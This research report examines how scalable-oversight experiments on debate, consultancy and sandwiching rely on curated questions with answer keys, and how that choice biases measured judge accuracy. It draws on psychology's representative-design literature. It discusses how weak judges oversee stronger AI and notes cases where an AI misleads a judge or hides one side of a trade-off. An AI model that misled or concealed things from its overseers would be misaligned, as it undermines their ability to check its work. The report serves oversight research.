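# How curated, puzzle-style tasks bias experiments on overseeing stronger AI systems

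## How oversight experiments work and why they use questions with known answers

Scalable oversight is the study of how a weaker supervisor can reliably judge the work of a stronger AI system. Developers need such methods because they train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards those rated highly. A rater who cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one will reward whichever looks right. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) argue in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that if developers keep training models this way, the feedback will have to stay accurate even after the models pass expert level.

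Methods for overseeing AI systems stronger than humans cannot yet be tested directly. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) laid out an experimental programme for the field and identified one obstacle, which was that no AI system yet exceeded human ability across the board. Models have improved a great deal since then, but better models do not remove a second obstacle. If a system outperforms every human at some task and a supervisor approves its answer, an experimenter would need someone who knows better than the system to check whether the supervisor was right, and by assumption no such person exists.

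Researchers therefore study an analogous situation. They give a supervisor who is weaker than the AI in some respect a set of questions whose answers they already know. This supervisor, called the judge, may be a person or a weaker AI model. Researchers then measure judge accuracy, the share of the judge's verdicts that match the recorded correct answers (the answer key).

### Sandwiching

The standard form of the analogy comes from Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), which proposed "sandwiching". The researcher picks a task at which an AI model is better than one group of people and worse than another. The less able group tries to get expert-quality work out of the model, using any tools and procedures that don't involve help from the experts. The experts check the work at the end. In one of Cotra's examples, people who cannot code try to match the performance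 of a coding model that software engineers have trained. In another, people who speak English or French, but not both, supervise a translation model.

The design is a bet that techniques that work in these experiments will keep working once a model outperforms everyone at a task and no more capable people are left to check its answers. Cotra expected that they probably would, provided they had let less able people reproduce the judgements of more able ones in several domains and at several levels of ability. A commenter on the essay was less hopeful, noting that clients and lawyers have had this problem for centuries, and that a client who knows the law as well as the purpose of the contract still tends to get a better contract.

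Cotra's proposal extrapolates from weaker AI to stronger AI, but not from clear questions to unclear ones. It did not need to, because its tasks were unclear from the start. Cotra wanted "fuzzy" tasks, such as giving health advice, that have no simple automatic signal of success, and advised against tasks for which a dataset already demonstrated the desired behaviour. Most of the experiments that followed instead used questions with known answers.

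### The protocols, on one example question

A question from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, illustrates how the main protocols differ. The question is which form of leadership got the most work out of participants in a 1939 experiment by the psychologists Lewin, Lippitt and White. The options are laissez-faire, democratic, authoritarian, and a mix of laissez-faire and democratic, and the answer key gives authoritarian. Kenton and colleagues cut questions of this kind down to two options, the keyed answer and a randomly chosen wrong one. In this example, the two options are authoritarian and democratic.

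In direct question answering, the judge picks an option without help. An oversight protocol that cannot beat this baseline has added nothing. For questions about a particular text, Kenton and colleagues ran the baseline twice, once with the text hidden from the judge and once with all of it visible.

In debate, two AI systems argue opposing sides and the judge decides between them. One debater argues that the authoritarian groups did the most work, and the other that the democratic groups did. In Kenton and colleagues' default set-up, the debate lasts three rounds, and each debater can read and answer what the other said in earlier rounds. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the protocol in 2018. They hoped that honesty would be the winning strategy, so that in every equilibrium of the game (a state in which neither debater could do better by changing its approach)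 both would tell the truth as convincingly as they could. A judge who has never read the 1939 study could then rely on the honest debater to expose a false account of it. The theory applies to debaters trained on the judge's verdicts until their strategies stabilize. Kenton and colleagues only prompted existing models to play the parts, and they acknowledge this difference.

In consultancy, a single AI argues for one answer, with no opponent, while the judge questions it. In most experiments the researchers assign the side, and they assign the wrong one half the time. The consultant is therefore as likely to argue for "democratic" as for "authoritarian", and a judge who believed every consultant would score 50%. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) credits the protocol to Michael and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023 as a baseline for debate. Kenton and colleagues say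 the even split simulates the worst case in training on human feedback, where raters cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They also concede that the split probably makes consultancy easy to beat.

In open consultancy, the AI argues for the answer it chose itself. If the model is wrong about the 1939 study, it will argue for "democratic" because it chose that answer, whereas in ordinary consultancy the experimenters would have assigned it the wrong answer. A judge who always believes the AI scores exactly as well as the AI does. Of these set-ups, this one is closest to ordinary use of AI, where, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out, the overseer is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. It also encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. *Confirmation bias* (2025) therefore uses open consultancy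 as its baseline and tests whether simple interventions improve on it.

### The first sandwiching experiment

Bowman and colleagues first tested Cotra's proposal in 2022. They used a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, which is now an old model. Participants soon learned to distrust its arithmetic.

The researchers used two tasks, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU's questions come largely from practice exams for school, university and professional students, and participants lacked some of the knowledge needed to answer them. QuALITY tests reading comprehension of texts of roughly 5,000 words. Reading one of these texts properly takes 15 to 30 minutes, so the researchers allowed only five to make participants rely on the assistant.

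The data-labelling company Surge AI supplied five participants for each task. They talked to the assistant however they liked, could clear the conversation and start again, and submitted an answer with a confidence rating. They answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. After every answer, the interface showed them the correct one, so they could learn which ways of questioning the assistant worked. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody overseeing a model on questions without known answers would have this feedback.

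Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

| Accuracy (%) | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Four people alone, confidence-weighted vote | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model alone, plain prompt | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with model, confidence-weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
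| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the assistant beat the model's best solo result by about ten points on both tasks. They beat their own unassisted scores by 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY. These results were encouraging for a method as crude as plain conversation, but the experiment used few people and few questions, and the expert figure for MMLU is a guess at how a committee of specialists would do.

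The results also leave out one participant from each group. These two scored higher unaided (84% on MMLU, 89% on QuALITY) than the model, so they could not serve as the less able participants that a sandwiching experiment requires. Bowman and colleagues admit that dropping them makes it harder to see cases in which assistance does not help.

The confidence results are more worrying. Access to the assistant raised participants' average confidence from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. When the pooled answer had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was correct only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY.

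One participant got the leadership question wrong using a technique that had worked well for the group. The participant put options to the assistant as separate true-or-false questions and reset the conversation in between, so that the assistant would not repeat an earlier mistake for consistency. In one conversation the assistant rejected laissez-faire leadership and named the democratic group as the most productive. In another it rejected authoritarian leadership and favoured a "participative" style. The participant chose "democratic". The agreement between the two conversations must have looked like corroboration, but both answers came from the same model and reflected the same error.

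### Why the answers have to be known

Nothing in that transcript reveals the mistake. Experimenters can identify it only because MMLU has an answer key, which is why they use questions with known answers. Without a key, they couldn't tell a judge the AI has misled from one it has informed, since both are confident and can give reasons.

In Cotra's design, experts judged whether answers were correct. Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with labels from an existing dataset, which let them score answers with no expert on hand. They described this as a relaxation of the proposal. Kenton and colleagues also used existing labels, and they replaced the human judges with weaker language models to save money and time. They could then run nine tasks with 128 questions each, using about five million model calls, a scale at which no panel of experts could have graded the answers.

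Using questions with known answers limits what an experiment can ask. Experts may disagree about an answer or object that a question makes no sense as posed, but a label records only one answer, so the experiment excludes such questions. Bowman and colleagues list this first among their limitations, calling theirs a "relatively unrealistic setting of unambiguous multiple-choice questions". Their participants' notes give a hint that this matters. On QuALITY, people found the assistant more useful for factual questions than for interpretive ones, such as what a story's message was, where it tended to invent things or rely on very weak evidence. The researchers did not report accuracy separately for the two kinds, so this is only an impression, but participants formed it even on a dataset with an answer key for every question.

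In this report, a curated task is a question that someone wrote or selected for an experiment so that it has one verified answer. A naturally occurring decision is a judgement that someone had to make in real work and that nobody selected for having a clear answer. The leadership question is curated. A manager deciding whether to run a struggling team more strictly faces a naturally occurring decision on much the same subject. It is unclear whether to judge the result by this quarter's output or by the number of people still on the team next year, and nobody will see how the option the manager rejects would have turned out.

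### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe this difference as one between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task is one where people can verify success and experts reliably agree, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task, such as identifying the objects in an image or deciding what a research paper implies, lacks clear criteria for a good answer, and reasonable experts may disagree about it. They treat crisp and fuzzy as the ends of a spectrum. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith describes a similar spectrum, from "number-go-up" research, which is judged by whether some metric improved, through normal science to conceptual work.

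A fuzzy task can be easy. Almost anyone can say whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could write down the rule they used. Finding a proof is a crisp task, since the result can be checked line by line, but it can be extremely hard and may take decades. Bowkis and colleagues worry specifically about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement goes wrong systematically, as when nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a light-carrying aether for which they had no evidence. They doubt that existing oversight protocols can cope with such tasks.

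*benchmarking real work*, an essay on testing AI at software engineering, calls a task fuzzy to the degree that it is hard to evaluate, either because the goal is unclear or because nobody can easily check whether the work met it. Fuzziness is separate from length. Rewriting a large program so that it passes a complete set of tests is long but not fuzzy, while telling a colleague whether a product is ready to ship takes one word and is fuzzy. According to the essay, though, longer software jobs do contain more fuzzy work, and benchmarks miss it because they exclude tasks that are hard to grade.

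Experimenters can make questions harder or longer and keep the answer key, but they cannot make them much fuzzier without losing it. Even the fuzzy tasks with labels may be unrepresentative. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike reports that a research team spent a good part of 2025 on oversight of hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. The team's best guess was that reasoning does not help on the fuzzy tasks for which it had labels. If that guess is right, requiring labels biases the sample of tasks.

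Such a skew could raise every protocol's score by a similar amount, so that the published accuracies are too high but debate still beats consultancy by the same margin. It could instead favour one protocol over another. For instance, debate might do better on questions where one debater can quote a decisive line, and lose its lead on decisions where no such line exists. Curated questions might also be harder than everyday decisions, since the people who build tests often look for questions that non-experts fail, and then the measured accuracies would be too low. Researchers therefore need to find out whether judges are more accurate on curated tasks than they would be on naturally occurring decisions, and whether the ranking of protocols is the same on both.

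## How the choice of questions changes measured accuracy

A judge's accuracy on a set of questions is an average over the types of question in the set, weighted by how common each type is. A judge who answers nearly all easy questions correctly and half of the hard ones will score higher on a mostly easy set than on a mostly hard one. An experiment on curated tasks measures the average for the mix of questions that the experimenters chose, but anyone who plans to rely on the judge needs the average for the mix of decisions the judge will face in real work (the target). The bias of the test is the judge's accuracy on the test minus the judge's accuracy on the target.

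To write this as a formula, let questions of type i make up a share pᵢ of the test and a share qᵢ of the target. Let aᵢ be the judge's accuracy on that type under the conditions of the test, and bᵢ the accuracy under the conditions of real work. Then, adding up over all types,

test accuracy − target accuracy = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) aᵢ + Σ qᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)

The first sum is the effect of the mix of question types. It is zero if every type is as common in the test as in the target. The second sum is the effect of judges doing better or worse on the same type of question outside the experiment.

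### An invented example

Suppose that, with the help of debate, a judge gets 88% of hard, clear questions right, but only 62% of ambiguous questions, where one answer is correct but informed people disagree about which. Experimenters who test only the hard, clear questions will report 88% accuracy.

Suppose 40% of the target decisions are hard and clear and 60% are ambiguous. If the judge does as well on each type as in the experiment, its accuracy on the target would be 0.4 × 88 + 0.6 × 62 = 72.4%. The test would then overstate accuracy by 15.6 points.

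Now suppose instead that the judge works where most decisions are routine. In this target, 80% of decisions are easy and clear, and the judge gets 97% of them right. The other 20% are ambiguous, and the judge gets 62% of those right. Accuracy on this target is 0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 62% = 90%, so the same test understates it by two points.

This judge's accuracy is 26 points lower on ambiguous questions than on hard, clear ones, and nine points higher on easy ones. The test therefore overstates accuracy whenever the target has more than about one ambiguous decision for every three easy ones, however many hard, clear ones it also has. Nobody could tell from the 88% alone whether a particular workplace exceeds that ratio.

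Someone who knows the shares can correct the published score by reweighting it, as pollsters do when too few young people answer a survey, but only if the test included some questions of every type. Many datasets, including the reading-comprehension dataset QuALITY, have gone through an ambiguity filter, a rule that drops questions on which informed annotators disagree or which they call unclear. If a dataset has no ambiguous questions, the experimenter has no results on them to reweight.

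Accuracy can also change within a type of question, which the second sum in the formula measures. Unlike Bowman and colleagues' participants, overseers at work do not learn the correct answer after each decision. If losing that feedback lowered the invented judge's accuracy on hard, clear questions from 88% to 80%, accuracy on the first target would fall further, from 72.4% to 69.2%. How much of the bias falls in each sum depends on how finely one divides the types. Suppose judges do worse on hard, clear questions at work because fewer of those questions can be settled by a line that a debater can quote. Splitting the type into questions with and without such a line would then turn a change within a type into a difference in the mix.

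### Accuracy levels and protocol rankings

One protocol's lead over another is also a weighted average over question types, but the values averaged are the leads on each type rather than the accuracies. Suppose the same invented judge scores 78% on hard, clear questions and 58% on ambiguous ones when helped by consultancy instead of debate.

| Invented accuracy (%) | Debate | Consultancy | Lead of debate |
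|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, clear questions (the whole test) | 88 | 78 | 10 |
| Ambiguous questions | 62 | 58 | 4 |
| Target with 40% hard and clear, 60% ambiguous | 72.4 | 66.0 | 6.4 |

Debate is still more accurate on the target questions, but its lead is about a third smaller. A developer deciding whether debate is worth the extra resources would need this smaller figure.

If debate is more accurate than consultancy on every type of question, it is also more accurate on every mix of those types, provided that accuracy within each type stays the same outside the experiment. The ranking can reverse only if consultancy is more accurate on some type. Suppose debate leads by ten points on clear questions, but consultancy scores 70% on ambiguous ones and debate 62%. Debate would then be less accurate overall if ambiguous decisions made up more than about 56% of the target, but a test with only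 clear questions could not show this.

A test can also understate accuracy while overstating the advantage of debate. On easy questions, no protocol has much room to improve on another. If judges were right on 96% of the easy, clear decisions with consultancy and 97% with debate, debate's lead in the mostly routine workplace would be only 1.6 points, although judges there would be more accurate than in the experiment.

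### Decisions with no correct answer

The 62% in the example assumes that each ambiguous question has a correct answer, even if informed people cannot agree on it. Some decisions have no correct answer. For the manager deciding how strictly to run a team, there may be no correct answer to how much extra output would justify losing a member of staff. Judge accuracy on such a decision is undefined rather than low.

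If 20 of every 100 decisions have no correct answer, the formula applies only to the other 80, and its shares must be calculated as fractions of those 80 so that they sum to one. The 20 need a different measure, such as whether the judge noticed that the question was open or whether the AI concealed one side of the trade-off. An experimenter could still create an answer key for them by polling experts, but the resulting score would measure how often the judge agreed with the majority, and it should not be averaged with scores on questions that have correct answers.

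### Brunswik's representative design

Psychologists ran into the problem of unrepresentative questions long before anyone experimented with AI oversight. In *The Cognitive Illusion Controversy*, Hertwig and Ortmann trace the criticism to Egon Brunswik, who in the 1940s accused fellow psychologists of a double standard for sampling people carefully but not situations, although they wanted to generalise to both.

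Brunswik's remedy was representative design. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) defines this as either drawing stimuli at random from the participants' environment or constructing stimuli that preserve that environment's properties. For questions, the first option is representative sampling, which means defining a population of questions and drawing from it at random. The usual alternative is systematic design, in which the experimenter varies one or a few factors and holds the others constant or lets them vary randomly.

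Brunswik tried out representative design in a study of how well people judge size. Koriat's *When Reality Is Out of Focus* describes how a graduate student went about her normal activities and, when interrupted at random moments, estimated the sizes of objects around her. Hoffrage and Hertwig add that she was interrupted indoors and outdoors, on the street and in the laboratory, and had to name whatever was most conspicuous to her at that moment. Her estimates were highly accurate. Brunswik conceded that the resulting sample might not represent life perfectly, but thought it more representative than anything a laboratory could construct.

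Systematic design is useful for finding out what causes what. Vision researchers have learned a great deal from the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Chase et al. (1998) point out in *Visions of rationality* that vision researchers do not conclude from this illusion that people are bad at judging length. Chase et al. complain that many researchers on judgement do conclude from their own laboratory puzzles that people have poor judgement.

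The best-known targets of that complaint were Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who had catalogued systematic errors in how people estimate probabilities and quantities. In their reply to critics, *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996), they explained that they had studied errors mainly to learn about the mental processes behind them, though they acknowledged that "the method has become a significant part of the message". They also denied that random sampling eliminates these errors. In several experiments, people gave too little weight to how common something was in a population even when they had drawn the samples from that population themselves. Representative sampling measures how often an error occurs in a given environment, and that rate may be high.

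### Selected questions and questions drawn at random

Research on confidence clearly shows how much the choice of questions can matter. In a typical experiment, participants answer general-knowledge questions with two options and say how sure they are of each answer, from 50% (a guess) to 100%. For decades, psychologists found that people were overconfident, meaning that their average confidence exceeded the percentage of questions they got right.

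Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, suspected that the choice of questions partly explained people's overconfidence. They proposed that people who do not know an answer look for a cue. Asked which of two West German cities is larger, a person might recall that only one has a team in the top football league. The city with the team was larger in 91% of such pairs. If people have learned from experience how reliable a cue is and report that as their confidence, they will be about right on average for cities in general, but overconfident if someone has picked out pairs for which the cue fails.

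Hertwig and Ortmann illustrate this with a person who knows nothing about Australian cities except that Canberra is the capital, and who therefore always picks Canberra as the larger of two cities. Among the 20 largest Australian cities, this is correct for 14 of the 19 pairs that include Canberra, or 74%, so a confidence of about 75% is reasonable. But if an examiner asks only about Canberra against Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane, Perth and Adelaide, the person will get all five questions wrong, with 75% confidence in each answer.

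People who write quizzes can skew measured accuracy without intending to, because they like surprising facts. Gigerenzer and colleagues observe that a general-knowledge test might well ask whether New York or Rome is further north, which almost everyone gets wrong, but is unlikely to ask the same about Berlin and Rome. They knew of no earlier study of confidence in general knowledge that drew its questions at random from a defined population.

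In the first experiment, 80 students at the University of Konstanz answered two sets of questions. One set had 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether the zip was invented before or after 1920. For the other, the researchers listed all 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, drew 25 at random, and asked which city was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. A second experiment, with 97 new students, used a fresh draw of 21 cities, which gave 210 pairs.

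| Percentages | Correct | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, selected questions | 52.9 | 66.7 | 13.8 |
| Experiment 1, random city pairs | 71.7 | 70.8 | −0.9 |
| Experiment 2, selected questions | 56.2 | 71.6 | 15.4 |
| Experiment 2, random city pairs | 75.3 | 78.1 | 2.8 |

On the selected questions, the students did little better than chance. On the random pairs, the same students got nearly three-quarters right, and their overconfidence almost disappeared. Even when students in the first experiment said they were 100% sure, they were right 72.4% of the time on the selected questions and 90.8% on the city questions.

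The researchers also tried to change performance in two ways that were more conventional. They warned half the students about overconfidence, and they offered half of them a chance to win 20 marks or a bottle of champagne for the best result. Neither made the students more accurate or less overconfident.

Calibration on the city questions might have been good because people judge their knowledge of cities well. To check, Gigerenzer and colleagues picked 50 pairs from the existing city data that matched the 50 general-knowledge questions in difficulty. Overconfidence reappeared on this matched set, with much the same relation between confidence and accuracy as on the general-knowledge questions, so the subject was not responsible for the good calibration. Because the researchers chose the matched set to have the same accuracy as the general-knowledge set, it cannot show how much of the 19-point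 gap in accuracy comes from selection and how much from the students knowing more about German cities.

After every 50 questions, the students guessed how many they had got right. Their guesses were off by about one on average for the selected questions, but about nine too low for the city questions. Gigerenzer and colleagues explain that the students were used to tests with questions chosen to catch people out, and assumed that the city questions were of that kind. Judges in an oversight experiment may also expect trick questions, and so may distrust the AI more than they would on an ordinary working day. That would change their accuracy even on the same type of question.

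### The objection from difficulty

Griffin and Tversky objected in 1992 that the city questions were easier than the selected ones, and that this alone could explain the result. Earlier studies had repeatedly found a hard-easy effect, in which people are overconfident on hard sets of questions and less overconfident, or even underconfident, on easy ones. The change usually comes where people get about 75% right. If difficulty determines overconfidence, it makes no difference whether a researcher gets an easy set by random sampling or some other way.

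A 1987 experiment by Ronis and Yates already counted against this explanation. They compared general-knowledge questions with predictions of upcoming basketball games. Participants were less overconfident about the predictions, even though they got fewer of them right. The hard-easy effect implies the opposite. Gigerenzer and colleagues remark that nobody could have selected the games for being misleading without knowing the results in advance.

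*Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) reviewed 130 independent sets of results from studies comparing people's confidence with their accuracy. Ninety-five used selected questions and 35 used questions drawn at random from a defined population. Average confidence was 73% for both. Accuracy was 64% on the selected questions and 72% on the random ones, so people were overconfident by nine points and one point respectively.

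To control for difficulty, Juslin and colleagues compared the random samples on which people scored below 70% with selected samples of equal difficulty. Accuracy was 65% in both groups, but overconfidence was ten points for the selected questions and five for the random ones. Difficulty does not explain that gap, but Griffin and Tversky were partly right, since some overconfidence remained on hard questions chosen at random. The comparison rests on only 12 random samples, and 17 of the 35 random samples in the whole review came from Juslin's own laboratory.

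Juslin and colleagues also argued that much of the hard-easy effect comes from how researchers calculate it. Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so if participants are unlucky on a set of questions, their lower accuracy makes the set look hard and the participants look overconfident. The confidence scale adds to the effect because it starts at 50% for questions with two options. When people are guessing, any error in reporting their confidence can only make it too high.

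They tried to remove both effects from their laboratory's data. To remove the first, they used half of the answers to measure how hard a set was and the other half to measure overconfidence, so that the same chance variation did not affect both figures. Before the corrections, overconfidence fell by about 6.3 points for every ten-point rise in accuracy. Afterwards, it fell by two points, a relationship that was no longer statistically significant. They caution that errors in the two corrections may have accumulated.

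Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, proved that the hard-easy effect must occur whenever mean confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does. Let d be the proportion correct on a test and f the mean confidence. The hard-easy effect means that overconfidence, f − d, tends to be lower on tests where d is higher, so the covariance of d and f − d is negative. This covariance equals cov(d, f) − var(d), and cov(d, f) is smaller than var(d) whenever f varies less than d.

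Almost any judge meets that condition, even one whose confidence is exactly right for every question, so that it says "80%" only when its chance of being correct is 80%. On a test of limited length, though, luck will push the proportion correct above or below the judge's mean confidence. The judge will therefore look underconfident on lucky tests, which will seem easy, and overconfident on unlucky ones, which will seem hard. Random error in reported confidence could in principle cancel this effect. But when Merkle assumed that judges' true confidence was spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the variance of that error had to reach about 0.167 to do so, while estimates from real experiments lie between 0.015 and 0.03. Greater overconfidence on harder datasets in oversight experiments is therefore not evidence of a flaw in the judges.

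This dispute is entirely about confidence. Selection lowers accuracy partly by making tests harder, so difficulty is not a competing explanation for lower accuracy. The size of the effect remains uncertain. The eight-point gap in Juslin and colleagues' review is a safer guide than the 19-point gap from Konstanz because it covers many subjects and laboratories. It may still be too small, because they classed a sample as selected whenever a study did not describe how its questions were chosen, and some of those samples may have been close to random.

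### When confidence is a guide to accuracy

Experimenters who have no answer key for some questions might hope to use the judges' confidence instead. On most tests, people are more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, so psychologists have often concluded that people can tell, to a useful degree, when they are right.

Koriat argues that this conclusion results from how researchers choose questions, and that representative sampling makes the problem worse. People have adapted to their environment, so they will usually get most of a random sample of questions about it right. When Koriat drew pairs of European countries at random and asked which had the larger population or area, participants scored nearly 80%. Such a sample has few questions that most people get wrong, and researchers need those questions to test whether people can sense their own errors.

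Koriat therefore assembled results from 16 experiments that included enough questions of this kind. The tasks included answering general knowledge questions, comparing the lengths of lines, remembering sentences and predicting other people's preferences. In all 16 experiments, participants who answered correctly were more confident than those who answered wrongly on questions that most people got right, but less confident on questions that most people got wrong.

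A further experiment gave 120 students five tasks. Its final analysis balanced 62 questions that most of the students got right against 62 that most got wrong.

| Percentages | Most people right | Most people wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.6 | 31.0 |
| Mean confidence | 70.0 | 69.8 |
| Confidence of those who answered correctly | 71.7 | 66.6 |
| Confidence of those who answered wrongly | 64.9 | 70.8 |

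Accuracy was less than half as high on the second kind of question, but mean confidence was almost the same. Koriat's explanation is that people feel confident when the considerations that come to mind all support the same answer. Since different people tend to think of the same considerations, confidence reflects how many others would give that answer. Confidence is therefore a good guide to the correct answer when the majority is usually right.

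Koriat sought out questions that mislead most people, so these experiments show what happens on such questions but not how common they are in everyday life. They do show that we can't assume a judge's calibration on a test will hold where the share of misleading questions is different. Suppose that judges who say "90% sure" are right 90% of the time on a curated dataset. If the decisions they face at work mislead most people more often, they may still say "90% sure" but be right far less often, and their stated confidence would not reveal the drop.

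### Which way the bias runs

In the psychologists' experiments, selecting the questions made people look worse than they were. The students in Konstanz did much better on the unselected questions. Curated tasks therefore don't always make judges look better, even though real work is messier than a quiz.

Their result does not show how the choice of questions changes measured accuracy in oversight experiments either. Test builders, like quiz writers, look for questions that trip people up, which lowers measured accuracy. They may also remove ambiguous questions, which raises it if judges do worse on those. The comparison between quiz questions and cities did not have this second effect, because every question in both sets had an undisputed answer. Which effect is larger depends on the dataset and the judge's task, so researchers have to measure both.

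Representative sampling can do part of that job by estimating the shares in the formula. A researcher could take every decision a company's staff made in one month to accept or reject an AI's work, draw a few hundred at random, and ask people who know the work to sort them into easy, hard and ambiguous. Nobody would need to know the right answers. The shares would still depend on which population the researcher chose, since a sample of all these decisions will contain a larger share of routine ones than a sample of only those where a mistake would do serious harm.

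The accuracies are harder to obtain. Gigerenzer and colleagues could score answers about any pair of cities they drew because official statistics gave the population of all 65, but no register lists the correct decision for each case in a company's files. Researchers who consult experts on uncertain matters have long faced the same problem. They measure each expert's reliability on seed questions with known answers and hope that it carries over to the questions they care about.

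## How the test questions are written, filtered and keyed

QuALITY and GPQA, two datasets that oversight researchers have used, select hard questions and remove ambiguous ones. Selecting hard questions lowers measured accuracy, while removing ambiguous ones raises it.

### The making of QuALITY

For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) started with 381 texts. Most were science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and the rest were magazine articles and other nonfiction. They hired 22 freelance writers, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. Two writers read each text in full and wrote ten questions apiece, which made 7,620 questions with four options each. The team asked for unambiguous questions that drew on several parts of the text, and paid bonuses for those that proved hard.

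Every question then went through two tests. In the first, five people read the question and its options, had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords, and then had another five seconds to choose an answer. Pang and colleagues classed a question as hard if most of these people got it wrong.

In the second test, annotators read the whole text with no time limit and answered all 20 questions about it. Three annotators answered each question meant for training models, and five answered each question meant for testing them. After each answer, the annotators said whether the question had a single best answer, how much of the text a reader would need, and which wrong option was the most tempting.

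Pang and colleagues used the majority answer as the key. They kept a question only if one option had more than half the votes and most annotators had called the question answerable and unambiguous. These conditions removed 883 questions, or 11.6%, and left 6,737. They didn't remove any questions based on the timed test, but used it to select 3,360 of the remaining questions as the HARD subset.

This ambiguity filter was fairly lenient, since a question could stay in even if two of the five annotators called it unclear. The pay may also have discouraged annotators from calling a question unclear when they expected the others to disagree, because they earned an extra 50 cents for each question on which both their answer and their opinion of its clarity matched the majority's.

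To measure human accuracy on the finished dataset, Pang and colleagues gave each of 367 questions to three new annotators. The majority vote matched the key on 97.0% of the easy questions and 89.1% of the HARD ones, so selecting hard questions lowers accuracy by several points even for people who can read everything. Ambiguity may account for part of that gap, because annotators called HARD questions clear slightly less often than easy ones (92.8% against 95.1%).

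Pang and colleagues classed 28% of a sample of 500 QuALITY questions as requiring interpretation or an understanding of symbolism. But an interpretive question entered the dataset only if most readers interpreted the text the same way.

### A stricter ambiguity filter for debates

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used QuALITY to test debate with judges who could not see the text, and they filtered the questions again. They took HARD questions about the Gutenberg stories and kept those for which every untimed annotator had chosen the keyed answer and called the question unambiguous. The question writer's answer also had to match the key, and the annotators' average rating had to indicate that answering required more than a sentence or two of the text. Finally, Khan and colleagues cut the four options to the right answer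 and the best distractor.

| Selection step | Likely effect on judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| Drop questions with no majority answer, or that most readers call unclear (Pang and colleagues) | Raises it |
| Keep questions that most people miss in 45 seconds (both teams) | Lowers it |
| Keep questions that every untimed reader answers as keyed and calls clear (Khan and colleagues) | Raises it |
| Drop questions that a sentence or two of the text can settle (Khan and colleagues) | Lowers it |
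| Use only little-known fiction (Khan and colleagues) | Lowers it, since judges have no background knowledge |
| Offer two options instead of four (Khan and colleagues) | Raises it, since guessing scores 50% instead of 25% |
| Use the most tempting wrong option (Khan and colleagues) | Lowers it, compared with a random wrong option |

A judge's accuracy depends partly on the number of answer options. A judge who knows half the answers and guesses the rest would score, on average, 62.5% with four options and 75% with two. Bowman and colleagues gave their participants four options, so the accuracies they report on QuALITY are not directly comparable with those from two-option debates.

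Khan and colleagues made these choices because they wanted questions that were hard enough to debate but had clear answers. They used the best distractor because a model that has to defend a plainly wrong answer often concedes, which makes the judge's task trivial. They recommend QuALITY over datasets such as MMLU for the same reason, since a long story contains quotations that can make either answer look right. So the selection began with the choice of dataset, before anyone filtered the questions.

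Khan and colleagues ended up with 200 usable questions for human judges, who could see each story only once. The supply of stories limited that number more than the strictness of the filter did, since the parts of QuALITY they used contain only 204 Gutenberg stories.

Requiring annotators to choose the keyed answer unanimously removes many contested questions but not all of them, and it removes more where there were five annotators than where there were three. If 80% of careful readers would choose the keyed answer to a question, three annotators would all choose it with probability 0.8³, or 51%, and five with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%. If 95% of readers would choose it, the probabilities are 86% and 77%. Requiring every annotator to call the question clear removes some of the contested questions that remain.

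The QuALITY questions most like a workplace decision that divides informed people are those on which careful readers of the whole story disagree. Khan and colleagues ran no debates on the questions that failed their filter, so their results do not show how much the filter raised accuracy. Their analysis of judges' mistakes gives only a hint. In 14% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the correct answer required large inferences or guesses beyond the text. If such questions made up less than 14% of all the debates, judges did worse on them than on others, but the researchers did not count how many appeared in the debates that judges got right.

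### The making of GPQA

David Rein and colleagues built GPQA in 2023 with oversight research in mind. It consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists can answer but other capable people cannot, even with the internet. Someone with a PhD in the relevant field, or studying for one, wrote each question. A second expert in the field answered it and commented, the writer revised it, and a third expert answered the revised version. Three people with expertise in other fields then tried to answer the question with unrestricted web access.

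The non-experts spent over half an hour per question on average and chose the keyed answer 34% of the time, according to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Guessing would have scored 25%. The experts who checked the questions chose the keyed answer 65% of the time, or 74% after adjusting for mistakes they recognised in retrospect.

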